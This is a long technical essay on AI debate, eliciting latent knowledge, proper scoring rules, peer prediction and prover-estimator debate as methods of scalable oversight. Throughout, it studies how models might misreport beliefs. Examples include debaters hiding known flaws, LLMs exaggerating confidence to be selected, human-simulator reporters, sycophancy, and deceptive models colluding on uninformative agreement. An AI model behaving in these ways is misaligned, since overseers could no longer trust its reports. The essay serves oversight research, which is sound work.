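A solution to ELK would fix debate in the cases where obfuscated arguments make it fail. Whenever the debaters reached a stalemate, the judge could ask an honest reporter attached to the same model whether the conclusion was true. The reporter would need a different reward from the debaters. Alice earns points for persuading the judge that RSA-2048 is prime, so training her to win would also train her to misreport what she believes. The judge could still get a wrong answer, because if both debaters were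 wrong about the conclusion, an honest reporter would repeat their mistake.

Whether debate requires solving ELK depends on what counts as success. Barnes and Christiano set out to "learn anything that a machine learning model knows". A debate protocol that achieved this would solve ELK, at least for questions the model can answer efficiently. So under this most ambitious standard, the two problems are equally hard by definition.

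By a more modest standard, debate can work without a solution to ELK. For example, people can use it to find a miscounted prime or to learn which version of a library a server runs. Christiano and colleagues judge that ELK would remain unsolved even if debate worked. This assumes that debate can work without revealing everything the model knows, and so without a solution to ELK.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* takes the modest standard. One of its key assumptions is that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments. This is a narrower requirement than having a general method for making models report their beliefs. A protocol might meet it by rewarding stated probabilities, or by establishing which arguments the debaters can search reliably. Such a protocol would cover many long arguments, including some that fail if any single step is wrong, but it would still miss whatever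 the model knows but can't support with an argument that people understand.

### Whether debate would still be useful after ELK

Debate might still be useful if ELK were solved, because a solution would only provide honest answers to questions that people know how to ask. Someone who has never learned Go lacks the concepts to ask a strong Go program about most of what it knows, and nobody expects a solution to ELK to teach them the game first.

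The same gap appears in ordinary decisions. In the 2018 example about where to go on holiday, Alice mentioned that the judge's passport wouldn't arrive in time for Bali. A judge with an honest reporter could have asked about the passport and got a correct answer, but might never have thought to ask. Debate gives Alice a reason to bring it up.

The judge could instead ask a broader question, such as "Is there anything I don't know that would change my mind about Bali?" An honest model could then mention the passport. For simple choices this would probably be enough, and it would replace much of what debate does. It gets harder when many considerations conflict, because whether the judge's mind changes will depend on which of them come up and in what order. An opponent who can answer each point is useful here even if both speakers are honest. The judge may also want help with a question that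 has no definite factual answer, such as which of two acceptable plans is better.

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) gives a separate reason to doubt that debate adds much. Young compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's judgements replace human ratings during training. Young uses the angles between the spaces in which two debating models represent information to measure how much their knowledge differs, and derives an exact formula for the advantage of debate. If the models have identical training data, debate reduces to something like RLAIF.

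This matters for self-play, where the debaters are copies of one model. But it doesn't settle whether ELK would replace debate, because identical knowledge doesn't guarantee honest reports. A copy of Alice may know about the passport just as she does, but the judge doesn't, and can still benefit when one copy is rewarded for mentioning what the other leaves out.

### Whether ELK is about obfuscated knowledge

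In January 2022, Ray returned to the relation between the two problems. He imagined adding two barristers to the SmartVault, the guarded room from the ELK paper, one presenting evidence for approving the vault's plan and the other evidence against it. It seemed to him that debate "would elicit compact/non-obfuscated knowledge", and he thought obfuscated arguments were debate's biggest known weakness.

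This left a puzzle, because the fact the owners want to learn may be simple, for instance that a screen stands in front of the camera and the diamond is gone. If they knew it, they would reject the plan. It doesn't look obfuscated, so it seems the barrister opposing the plan could just tell them.

The reply to Ray was that ELK does involve the kind of knowledge that debate can't handle. The system predicts the video using a large network of variables and probabilities, and the only reason people have to trust that network is that its predictions have been good. If two debaters disagree about whether the diamond is gone, the one who says it is must show both that the network describes the room correctly and that, according to the network, the diamond is gone. Even when the second part is short, the first may rest on an enormous amount of data.

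Someone must also choose which part of the model's picture to show, because a person could look at only a small fragment of it. One fragment might make the plan look safe and another make it look like a theft, and there may be no short proof that either is the right one to look at. On this view, ELK requires the model to report accurately whichever fragment a person asks about, without inventing a different one. If the owners ask where the diamond is, the model should report where its own representation places it.

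So a fact can be short while its justification is long. Debate requires a justification that survives an opponent's attack, while ELK requires only the fact. ELK therefore aims to cover more knowledge, but the judge loses the usual way to tell an honest answer from a dishonest one. The owners need the model to report its representation because they can't check that representation against the room themselves.

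### Translation without parallel texts

Christiano gives an example of how a model can know something without having a compact argument for it. A language model is trained on a huge amount of English and a huge amount of text in a language that no English speaker understands, with no translated documents. It learns to write fluently in both languages, and it probably learns enough about what their words refer to that it could translate between them. People would like to train it to translate, but they can't tell a good translation from a bad one.

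Suppose two debaters disagree about the meaning of one word in a sentence. Alice says the sentence means the traveller was late, and Bob says it means the traveller was tired. The model favours "late" because of how the word is used across thousands of passages, in which people apologise, hurry or miss boats. No single passage is decisive, since tired people do some of those things too.

Suppose each of 10,000 passages makes "late" more likely than "tired" by a factor of 1.001, independently of the others. The combined factor is 1.001 to the power of 10,000, or about 22,000. A model that had learned from all the passages could be nearly certain of the meaning. A judge who started undecided would move from 50 per cent to about 50.02 per cent after reading one passage, and to only about 52.5 per cent after a hundred.

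Alice could try to defend her translation by recursive debate, an approach Barnes described to Filan for any rule of thumb that a model has learned in training. The debater states how well the rule worked on each half of the data, and the opponent challenges whichever figure is wrong. In principle they could repeat this down to a single passage, but neither debater remembers how well the rule did on each part, because a reasonably efficient learner discards that information. Bob may be sure that Alice's total is wrong without knowing which half to dispute, so the honest debater is in the same position as in the factoring debate.

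This problem arises even without a deceptive argument, because the honest debater has no argument of manageable length. The judge can still ask, "What does this sentence mean?", and the model has an answer. The example is therefore a case of ELK that debate cannot verify.

It also shows how the human simulator would go wrong. A person who doesn't know the language would find almost any fluent, sensible English sentence believable as a translation, so the simulator can produce one that has little to do with the original. Training on the person's ratings could reward that sentence as highly as a faithful translation.

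### Imitative generalisation

Barnes told Filan that the team was "going to need another piece in order to know everything the model knows". She meant imitative generalisation, an idea of Christiano's also called "learning the prior". It tries to put what a model could learn from data into a form people can use, so that nobody has to extract it later from a model that learned it in another form.

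For translation, the useful form might be a glossary and grammar, which one can call z. Training searches for the z that would best help a person predict the texts. Write x for the beginning of a passage and y for its continuation. The method scores each candidate by

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where both kinds of probability are human judgements. P(z) is how plausible a person finds the glossary before looking at the texts, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person using the glossary would give to the actual continuation. The sum runs over all the passages. Because nobody could make so many judgements, a model trained to imitate people makes most of them.

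Suppose two glossaries differ only in whether the disputed word means "late" or "tired", and a person initially finds "tired" a hundred times more plausible. The 10,000 passages favour "late" by about 22,000 to 1, so "late" still ends up ahead by about 220 to 1. Neither debater has to remember the passages, because training adds up the evidence as it goes. People then use the winning glossary to translate new sentences, and a second model learns to imitate their translations.

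In ELK's terms, that second model is a human simulator, but it simulates a person who has a good glossary instead of one who can't read the language. Given a sentence unlike those in its training data, it should translate as that person would.

In ordinary training, many functions may fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, and the learning algorithm selects one in ways that people don't control. Imitative generalisation instead relies on a person's judgement of which explanation is plausible. For example, if the data came only from calm weather, a person would doubt a glossary in which the ordinary word for "wind" also meant "north", even if it had fit all the data so far.

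The method requires very accurate human judgement. In the translation example, each passage favours the right glossary by only one part in a thousand. Random errors in people's estimates would tend to cancel out over 10,000 passages, but a consistent bias of one part in a thousand towards the wrong glossary would cancel all the evidence. The task would be easier with more informative passages or a word with a more distinctive use.

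A harder problem is that z may have to be enormous. A person can consult a glossary for one language, but what a large model learns from its training data might not fit into any document a person could use. If z leaves some of it out, the translator will miss that part of what the larger model knows, and people will still need ELK for it. If z is itself a large model that answers questions about its contents, people will need a way to check the answers. Debate is an obvious candidate, but a debater could then defend a false claim about z with an obfuscated argument.

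Barnes and Christiano thought machine learning experiments and theory were probably better ways to investigate this approach than more debates between people. Replies based on stated probabilities are instead meant to get useful reports from debaters without first putting everything they know into human terms.

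## What scoring rules can make a debater report

A supervisor can't see a debater's credence, but can score the probability it states against what turns out to be true. Under the rules that Barnes and Christiano adopted in 2020, a debater tries to maximise its expected score of this kind instead of its chance of winning.

### The logarithmic score

If a debater states a probability q that a claim is true, the logarithmic score is ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false, measured in nats (named after the natural logarithm). The best possible score is 0, which a debater gets by being certain and right. Being certain and wrong scores minus infinity, so nobody should state exactly 0 or 100 per cent without being sure.

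A scoring rule is proper if the speaker's expected score is highest when it states its real credence, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. For a debater with credence p, the expected score from stating q, and the slope of that score, are:

E(q) = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

E′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope is positive when q is below p, zero when q equals p, and negative when q is above p, so the debater does best by stating p. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves this result in much the same way.

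In the case that troubled Barnes and Christiano, the honest credence is 98 per cent and a rival states 99.99 per cent:

| Outcome | Chance | Score for stating 98 per cent | Score for stating 99.99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98 per cent | −0.0202 | −0.0001 |
| The claim is false | 2 per cent | −3.912 | −9.210 |
| Expected score | | −0.098 | −0.184 |

The rival still makes the better forecast in 98 cases out of 100, but it gains only 0.02 nats in each of them and loses 5.3 nats in each of the other two. Exaggerating therefore lowers its score by about 0.086 nats on average. This expected loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the real credence and the stated one, which is the measure Barnes and Christiano chose.

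Debate can stay a contest under this rule if each debater's reward is its own score minus its rival's, which Barnes and Christiano describe informally as the "amount of evidence for one debater over another". A debater's statement doesn't affect its rival's score, so the debater still does best by stating its real credence.

### Subclaims that can't both be true

In the debate about RSA-2048, conditioning means that Bob gives 50 per cent to Alice's claim that no factor lies below X and, assuming that claim is true, 0 per cent to her claim that none lies above X.

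The log score suits this arrangement because logarithms turn products into sums:

ln q(A and B) = ln q(A) + ln q(B given A)

If both subclaims are true, Bob's two scores add up to the score he would get for a single forecast about the pair. The second forecast is scored only if the first subclaim is true. If Bob repeated "50 per cent" for the second subclaim, he would lose 0.69 nats every time the first one was true, whereas he loses nothing by saying 0 per cent.

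Conditioning also changes what Bob can say about an obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves, exactly one of them false. He doubts the first leaf by 1/1,024. If the first 512 leaves are true, the error must be among the other 512, so he doubts the next one by 1/512. If all the others are true, he is certain that the last is false. His probability that every leaf is true is then:

1,023/1,024 × 1,022/1,023 × … × 1/2 × 0/1 = 0

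This matches what Bob knows about the conclusion. But his last forecast is very hard to score, because the judge would first have to establish that the other 1,023 leaves are true. If the judge checks only the last leaf and finds it true, Bob can reply, without contradicting himself, that the flaw must be in an earlier leaf. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument.

### What a false doubt costs

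Barnes and Christiano don't calculate how strongly a score would discourage that lie, so the figures here are a new, rough calculation from the formula. Suppose Alice's argument is sound and Bob, who knows this, pretends to think each of its 1,024 leaves has a 1/1,024 chance of being false. The judge checks one leaf and finds it true. Bob scores ln(1,023/1,024), or about −0.001 nats. He would have scored almost exactly 0 by stating his real credence.

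The incentive favours honest reports, but it shrinks as the argument grows. After ten more rounds of splitting, the argument has about a million leaves, and the penalty for the same lie is a millionth of a nat for each leaf the judge checks. The penalty for overconfidence is a little larger. If Alice defends an obfuscated argument of 1,024 leaves by claiming to be 99.999 per cent sure of each, when her real credence is 99.9 per cent, she expects to lose about 0.0035 nats per leaf checked.

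The Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper. Under it, the penalty for Bob's false doubt would be the square of 1/1,024, about a thousand times smaller than under the log score.

### When winning also pays

These small costs have to compete with anything else the debater gains from its report. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse this conflict in groups of language models where a coordinator uses only the contributions with the highest stated confidence. A model just below the cutoff can get itself selected by exaggerating slightly. If selection is worth b, the exaggeration needed is d, and the Brier score has weight η in the reward, exaggerating pays whenever

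b > ηd²

Some models will be close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating, however large the weight on the scoring rule. The same result applies to a debater who would win, and gain 1, by falsely reporting a doubt of 1/1,024 about a leaf. Removing that incentive would take a weight of about a million on the Brier score, or about a thousand on the log score.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models respond to such incentives. They fixed each model's answer and evidence, then had it restate its confidence under different rewards. When selection was the only reward, stated confidence was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request, on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the models that could cross the cutoff, 95.8 per cent did so. Adding a Brier score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed.

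One remedy, which Zhou and colleagues take from Boutilier, is to subtract from each model's reward exactly what it gained by being selected, so that the best report depends only on the proper score. Their own mechanism also subtracts any loss the model's selection causes the others, and adds a reward if its contribution turns out to be good when checked. They tested both methods by giving the models a tool that showed the expected reward for each possible report. The average gap between stated and initial confidence was 0.325 with the plain Brier score, 0.007 with the simpler remedy and 0.014 with the new mechanism. The new mechanism did slightly better at the cutoff, with 0.8 per cent of models crossing it, compared with 2.1 per cent under the simpler remedy. Under both methods the designer must know the value of being selected, because any gain left over brings back the incentive to exaggerate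 near the cutoff. In debate, the subtraction would mean cancelling the reward for winning and rewarding only accuracy, but accuracy is hard to establish for the claims that debaters dispute.

The judge could also increase Bob's penalty by checking one leaf at random and multiplying the score by 1,024. Bob's false doubt would then lower his score by about 1 nat per debate on average, as much as if the judge had checked every leaf. Zhou and colleagues use the same correction for outcomes they can verify only sometimes, dividing each score by the probability of a check. The correction leaves the expected reward unchanged but makes individual rewards vary more. It also requires random checks, whereas in recursive debate a debater chooses the leaf.

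The judge's mistakes can still distort the score after it is multiplied. Suppose an honest debater doubts each leaf of a sound argument by 0.001 per cent, and Bob pretends to doubt it by 1/1,024. The honest debater gains about 0.001 nats on Bob with each correct ruling and loses 4.6 nats to him each time the judge wrongly rules a leaf false. The honest debater therefore outscores Bob on average only if the judge wrongly rejects fewer than about one sound leaf in 4,700. In their physics debates, Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect judges to be even 99 per cent confident about a leaf.

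### Who settles the claim

A supervisor can score a stated probability only after finding out whether the claim was true. Researchers can check this easily when they train language models on questions with known answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes the standard reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Adding a proper score gives the model a reason to state its confidence accurately.

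On ELK's hard questions, the only outcome available to score a reporter against may be a person's conclusion. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor gives a 1 per cent chance that the diamond is still there, but a 95 per cent chance that people who watch the video will label it safe. A reporter scored against those labels has an expected log score of about −4.4 nats if it states 1 per cent and about −0.2 if it states 95 per cent. The scoring rule is still proper, but it rewards the reporter for predicting the person's verdict, so training favours the human simulator.

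The same applies at the leaves of a debate. Scoring rewards accurate credences about the facts if the judge decides the leaves correctly, but if the judge makes predictable mistakes, it rewards predicting those mistakes accurately. So with scoring, the argument still has to end in claims that a person can judge reliably.

### Calibrated reports that hide knowledge

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days to which they give a 70 per cent chance of rain. A forecaster who knows exactly which days will be wet can be perfectly calibrated and still conceal that knowledge. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, they can say "30 per cent" every morning.

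A proper score penalises the constant forecast, which averages −0.61 nats a day, while a forecaster who knew the weather and stated it would score 0. *RL-ARC* (2026), which trains reasoning models to state their confidence, notes that accuracy and calibration are distinct but that a rule such as the Brier score can reward both. So a debater has a reason to disclose what it knows when someone can determine whether the claims are true.

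But a judge can't tell from a poor score whether the forecaster is hiding something. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) divides the expected penalty into an entropy, which measures the forecaster's real uncertainty, and a divergence, which measures how far its statement departs from its credence. If an ignorant forecaster says 30 per cent every day, the whole penalty of 0.61 is entropy. If a forecaster that knows the weather says the same, the whole penalty is divergence, but the judge sees the same forecasts and the same score.

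A debater could hide the location of a flaw and stay calibrated. If one of an argument's 1,024 leaves is false, a debater who knows which one could still state a doubt of 1/1,024 for every leaf. Naming the false leaf would improve the expected score by only about 0.008 nats per leaf checked at random. A debater who would lose the debate by naming it has a much stronger reason to keep quiet.

### Scoring answers against other answers

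Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty when nobody can check whether a claim is true. In the version that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, a person earns more the better their report predicts that of another, randomly chosen person. Economists developed the method for settings such as product reviews, where no one has a list of correct answers. Researchers have recently applied it to language models.

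Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use several models that answer the same question and a separate model, the expert, that predicts their answers. The expert estimates the probability of a target model's answer twice, once without help and once after seeing a source model's answer. The source's reward is:

ln P(target's answer given source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

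Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two models each judge it correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently. If the first believes the claim, the second does too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. An expert who expects honest answers can then reward the first model without anyone knowing whether the claim is true, giving it an average of 0.07 nats for reporting its belief and −0.21 for reporting the opposite.

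Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior probabilities, it is an equilibrium for every model to answer honestly, meaning that no model gains by changing its own strategy alone. No other equilibrium in their setting gives any model a higher reward. They then tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, using the known answers only to measure accuracy. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the one with the higher peer prediction score, and recovered most of the loss. The expert model had only 135 million parameters, yet this training worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly.

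Weak experts often did better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert who can't work out the answer relies more on the source, so a misleading source harms its prediction more and scores lower. This is encouraging for scalable oversight, where the supervisor knows less than the model. But the results varied widely across the 36 pairings of experts and answering models they tried, with the honest copy of a model outscoring its deceptive copy on anywhere from 44 to 81 per cent of questions. Average scores across models and subjects correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

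Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, guard against models that simply agree. Several models judge whether each answer in a batch is correct, and a table counts how often each pair of models gives each combination of verdicts. The reward depends on the table's determinant, which for the two 80 per cent accurate models, using proportions, would be:

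0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09

If one model always says "correct", half of the table is empty and the determinant is zero. If a model reverses every verdict, the determinant is −0.09. The method multiplies the determinants from two separate sets of questions, so reversed verdicts get the same reward as honest ones. The reward therefore falls when verdicts lose information, but it doesn't depend on which label means "true".

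Three judging models of about 7 billion parameters each, voting by majority after this process, answered 70.7 per cent of questions correctly on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 60.0 per cent for the best alternative. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, accuracy rose from 18.1 to 22.5 per cent, still below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The theory also assumes that the models' judgements are independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues justify this by running the models separately, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

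### Agreement on something other than the truth

Peer prediction works only if the models cannot predict one another better than by reporting what they believe. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in the original method, uninformative equilibria can score at least as well as honest ones. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues with four answering models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models outscored honest ones once they made up half the group. The method worked better with a much smaller expert, although results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

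The danger for ELK is that both models might be human simulators, which report what a person would believe. Suppose both models in the earlier example can predict the person's verdict perfectly, and the person accepts half of all claims. If both report that verdict, they always agree. Once the expert has learned this, each model earns ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about ten times the reward for honesty. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only reports that a model derives from its own private answer.

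A related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Suppose the group expects half its members to share the user's view, but 90 per cent do. A model that always agrees with the user scores 0.59, and one that reports its own view scores 0.37 on average. If only 10 per cent share the user's view, agreeing scores −1.61 and honesty still averages 0.37. Honesty scores higher on average if both kinds of question are equally common, but training on a batch where the user is usually right could reward sycophancy. If every member of the group gives the same answer, they all score zero, so training cannot correct them.

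Other researchers look for answers that fit together within one model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained on such labels, without human labels, scored about as well on average as a version trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. According to the theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this kind succeed when what the model learned in pretraining closely approximates the process that generated the data. They draw on knowledge the model already has and can't correct a mistaken but coherent picture of the world.

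Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that earlier tests were too easy. They built datasets in which some other feature was more prominent than truth, the two answers weren't equally common, or some questions had no well-defined answer. None of the methods they tried performed reliably on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. Questions on which a plausible falsehood fools people could well pose the first challenge, since what people believe would be more prominent than the truth.

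Prover-estimator debate instead rewards probabilities that an opponent can't exploit, so the judge doesn't have to know the truth of every claim the debaters make.

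## Prover-estimator debate: estimates the opponent cannot exploit

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument in recursive debate because he has to choose the branch that contains the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave that choice to Alice in a protocol they first published in June 2025. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw in her argument, she can't show that Bob was wrong to allow for one in his estimates.

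Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer is fairly sure that it has bugs but can't point to them, and the programmer probably can't either. In recursive debate, the reviewer would have to name a faulty step. In prover-estimator debate, he can instead give each part of the function a probability of working, such as 80 per cent. To gain anything, the programmer has to pick a part and say whether 80 per cent is too high or too low.

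### The rules

Alice first answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states a probability p that the answer is yes. A random draw then comes up "yes" with probability p, and Alice receives a bonus of 1 point if the draw matches her answer. The rest of the debate is about Bob's estimates. Each round starts with a current claim and the probability p that Bob has already given it:

1. Alice says whether p is too high, too low or about right.
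2. She splits the current claim into subclaims. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand turns true or false answers for the subclaims into a verdict on the claim.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which may depend on the answers to earlier subclaims.
4. Random draws turn his probabilities into answers, and the rule turns those answers into a verdict.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

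Alice's reward in round k is

r^k × a × (v − p)

where v is 1 if the verdict is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The factor a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The reward ratio, r, is greater than 2, so the stakes rise with every round. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

This reward checks whether Bob's estimates are consistent. Suppose Bob gave the current claim a probability of 30 per cent, but his estimates for its subclaims make the verdict true 70 per cent of the time. Alice then gains 0.4 × r^k on average if she said "too low" and loses that much if she said "too high". She gains nothing by complaining that Bob must be wrong somewhere.

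In the last round, the current claim is a leaf, and the human judge supplies v. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate provides any evidence the judge needs, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate took. The judge decides only this leaf, and every earlier round compares Bob's estimates with each other.

### The factoring debate again

Suppose Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives her claim a probability of 0. To keep the example small, we consider only the smaller of the number's two factors and assume that the judge can check a whole range after one split. A real debate would involve both factors and many more rounds of splitting.

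Alice's subclaims are that the smaller factor is not below X and that it is not above X. Exactly one is true, and both debaters think each is 50 per cent likely. Bob again gives the first subclaim a probability of 1/2. He gives the second a probability of 0 if the first is true and 1 if the first is false. One drawn answer is therefore always true and the other false, so the verdict on "RSA-2048 is prime" is always "false". That agrees with Bob's original estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check.

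If she continues with the first subclaim, the estimate is 1/2 and the subclaim is true half the time. Whether she says the estimate is too high or too low, she is right half the time, so she gains nothing on average.

The second subclaim is a problem for Bob. Under the 2025 rules, his estimate for it depends on the answer drawn for the first, but that answer came from a random draw and carries no information about where the factor is:

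| Alice continues with | Bob's estimate | How often it is true | What Alice says | Alice's average gain, as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first subclaim | 1/2 | Half the time | Either | 0 |
| The second, after the draw "true" | 0 | Half the time | Too low | 1/2 |
| The second, after the draw "false" | 1 | Half the time | Too high | 1/2 |

So Alice can profit from a lie even though Bob's estimates match his beliefs exactly. Bob could protect himself by giving the second subclaim a probability of 1/2 regardless of the draw. But then his estimates would again imply a 25 per cent chance that RSA-2048 is prime, and he would have to give the same figure for the main claim or lose points for inconsistency.

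In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a revision correcting an error in the main theorem of the first version. The original definition of stability limited changes in conditional probabilities, while the corrected one limits changes in marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim without conditioning on the answers to the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors, found and fixed the error.

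Marginal probabilities also solve the problem in the factoring case. Bob can assign a 1/2 chance to only the first subclaim being true and a 1/2 chance to only the second being true. This gives "RSA-2048 is prime" a probability of 0, so he is consistent. When the debate moves to either subclaim, he estimates its marginal probability, 1/2, so Alice has to guess the direction of his error whichever one she picks.

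### Why a lie earns almost nothing

In the factoring debate, it was obvious what Bob should say. The proof of soundness has to show that he can find suitable estimates for any argument Alice might make, even one whose subclaims he can't evaluate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this by constructing estimates that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth.

Imagine a test that looks at a question, a list of true or false answers to the subclaims and Bob's estimates, and then returns a number between −1 and 1. Someone runs it over many questions, first with the correct answers and then with answers drawn at random from Bob's estimates. The estimates are indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test f in a given set,

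|average of f with correct answers − average of f with drawn answers| < δ

for some small number δ. The set contains the tests that one could carry out by consulting Alice a limited number of times and doing some further calculation. It doesn't contain tests that would require factoring an enormous number, because Alice can't do that either.

The construction starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test can distinguish the drawn answers from the correct ones, the procedure shifts the estimates in the direction the test indicates, then adjusts them so that they are valid probabilities again. It repeats this until no test succeeds. This is online gradient descent, a standard method in which each correction may depend on all the earlier ones.

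In an argument with ten subclaims, one chosen at random is false. Bob starts by giving each a 50 per cent chance of being true. Alice could gain by always saying "too low", since nine in ten are true. The procedure tests Bob's estimates against this strategy and raises them to about 90 per cent. If the flaw is instead in the last subclaim 30 per cent of the time, and Alice knows this, she could gain by saying that 90 per cent is too high for that subclaim, so the procedure lowers it to about 70 per cent and raises the others to about 92. Bob's final estimates account for every pattern that Alice could have exploited, but he still doesn't know which subclaim is false in any particular argument.

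With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations of answers, and a known bound on online gradient descent implies that the number of corrections is at most proportional to 2^q/δ². Each correction has to adjust all 2^q probabilities, so computing the final estimates takes work proportional to 2^(2q)/δ², with further factors for the length of the question and the work of running the tests.

Alice's reward in any round depends on her choices, the answers and Bob's estimates, so one of the tests can compute it. She therefore gains very little from each round, at most 2δ in expectation if the last round is worth 1 point. One δ comes from the difference between the answers drawn in that round and the correct ones, and the other from the difference between Bob's previous estimate and the truth. Her only other possible gain is the bonus, which Bob's opening estimate makes unlikely when her answer is wrong.

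Nobody could run this procedure, because checking whether a test has succeeded requires the correct answers, and computing those could take exponential time. The proof shows that a Bob of limited size exists who would limit Alice's gain to almost nothing, but it doesn't show that training will find him. In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Jacob Pfau gave this as one possible reason to doubt that the result matters in practice.

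### Why the truth earns something

If an honest Alice also earned nothing, she would have no reason to prefer the truth. Her strategy is to answer the main question correctly and then respond to Bob's estimates. If an estimate is off by more than ε, she says which way it is wrong. Otherwise she says "about right". She then continues with the subclaim he has misjudged most.

Suppose Bob assigns a true claim a probability of 10 per cent. He must either keep misjudging claims until the judge contradicts him or return to accurate estimates before then. If he returns, then in the last round where his estimate for the claim is off by more than ε, his estimates for the subclaims must all be within ε of the truth. Otherwise Alice would have picked an inaccurate one, and the next round would also have had a large error.

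Alice's argument now has to be stable. In the 2025 version, the main theorem requires that if every subclaim estimate is within ε of the truth, the verdict drawn from those estimates is right to within ε/2 on average. Bob's old estimate was off by more than ε, so it differs from his new ones by at least ε/2, in the direction Alice named. She therefore earns at least ε/2 times the stake.

She may have lost points before that, because Bob could have backed up one false estimate with others that were even more misleading. The stakes must rise fast enough to make up for those losses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a ratio equivalent to 8/ε. With ε = 0.1, each round is worth 80 times as much as the one before:

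| Round in which Bob's estimates become accurate | Stake | The least Alice gains | The most she can have lost before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| Second | 6,400 | 320 | 80 |
| Third | 512,000 | 25,600 | 6,480 |

If the ratio r were only 5, the second round would be worth 25 points. Alice might gain 1.25 from catching Bob after losing as much as 5 in the first round, so Bob could do well by lying first and correcting himself later. When Bob's final mistake may be as small as ε, a stake of r^k guarantees Alice a gain of only about ε × r^k. This must at least match the r^(k−1) she may have lost in the previous round, so r must be at least 1/ε. The trainer's choice of r also determines how stable Alice's arguments have to be.

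The corrected notion of stability gives a simpler account of the same trade-off. According to Li and colleagues, it is equivalent to a bound on fractional block sensitivity (ρ), a measure from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. If no marginal estimate is off by more than e, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρ × e. In a vote where two thirds of the papers in a field actually support a claim, ρ is 4.

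Suppose Bob exploits this fully, misjudging the main claim by 80 percentage points, its subclaims by 20 and theirs by 5. With ρ = 4, all these estimates can be consistent with one another, so Alice may gain nothing until the judge decides the leaf. If the three rounds are worth 4, 16 and 64 points, the judge's verdict earns her 64 × 0.05 = 3.2 points on average. She would have earned the same if the judge had corrected Bob's 80-percentage-point error in the first round (4 × 0.8), because the stakes quadruple each round while Bob can shrink his error by at most a factor of four.

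This holds however he divides up the error. Write e_k for his error about the claim in round k, and set r equal to ρ. Alice's expected reward in each round before the last is at least

ρ^k × (e_k − ρ × e_(k+1)) = ρ^k × e_k − ρ^(k+1) × e_(k+1)

and in the last round it is ρ^k × e_k. When one adds up the rounds, everything cancels except ρ × e_1, where e_1 is Bob's error about the main claim. The bonus adds 1 − e_1 on average. Since ρ is at least 1, an honest Alice with a stable argument can expect at least 1 point whatever Bob says. Against the Bob of the soundness proof, an Alice who lies about the main claim can expect close to zero.

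### What the theorems guarantee, and at what cost

The main theorem of the 2025 version concerns yes-or-no questions of length n. The correct answer, whether yes or no, must have a proof that someone could check in about n^c steps with the help of human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that Alice can answer every subclaim of her honest argument and that the argument is stable. Each condition may fail on a fraction γ of the questions.

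Completeness then means that, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest Alice expects at least (1 − ε)/n points against any Bob, however powerful. Here the units make the last round worth 1 point, which shrinks the opening bonus to 1/n. Soundness means that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob against whom her average reward is at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/n + η

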